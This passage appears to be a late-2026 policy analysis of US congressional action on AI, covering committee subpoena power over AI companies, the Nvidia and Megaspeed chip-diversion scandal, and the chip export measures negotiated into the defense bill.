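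A new AI committee's influence would depend largely on whether it could approve legislation. The House committee on China held a revealing hearing on superintelligence in 2025 but could not send a bill to the floor. An AI committee with the same limits would educate its members but leave the existing chairs in charge. A committee with the power to approve bills could cover testing, liability and export controls in a single bill, but leaders would have to take that power from colleagues whose support they need.

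### Subpoenas

From January 3, Democrats will control the committees' subpoenas, which they can use to investigate AI companies without 60 votes or Trump's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists what members plan to investigate. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, promised to keep investigating how Nvidia's most advanced chips reached China. Other targets include government surveillance contractors and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. A committee could then subpoena the logs that OpenAI did not give Casar in August to establish what happened during the test, though it could not use a subpoena to make the company run later tests more safely.

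### Nvidia and the chip measures

The AI measures closest to becoming law in early December concerned exports. Lau and colleagues summarize an October 29 New York Times story reporting that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang an asset of Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, and was close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped divert restricted chips to China. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on November 12. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump pressed its directors.

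Huang told Congress he had not known that she might be an intelligence asset or that chips were going to China through Megaspeed. Licensing records that House Republicans released on November 19 showed that the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped as of May, when the records end, and Nvidia said it had since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China.

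Members had been working on tighter chip controls for months, and a House committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2 in January. A weaker measure would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, but Nvidia and the White House had gotten negotiators to drop it from the defense bill in 2025. The scandal made it much harder for Nvidia to get such a measure dropped again. Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions to this year's bill.

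Negotiators agreed to include three measures, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

| Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restricts Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Requires exported AI chips to have location tracking or inventory monitoring |
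| MATCH Act | Restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China, after talks with allies whose companies make it |

The ban on Blackwell-class sales would mostly put an existing policy into law, since Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have those chips, but the White House could then no longer allow sales just by changing its policy. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act so that foreign companies, such as the Dutch company ASML, could ask permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban.

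A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the measures would repeat a mistake he voted for in 1998. Congress restricted satellite exports that year, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He also points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite case is a fair warning about restricting exports of equipment that other countries can make. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence, because China was trying to replace American chips anyway and the figures don't show how many chips Huawei would have sold without the controls.

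The chip measures would not require American companies to test frontier models, report accidents or keep systems under human control. The House's version of the defense bill contains an AI incident reporting program, but it covers only the Defense Department's systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the measures on December 3, shortly before his committee questioned Huang. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. As of December 4, the negotiators had not released the final defense bill. Both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it.
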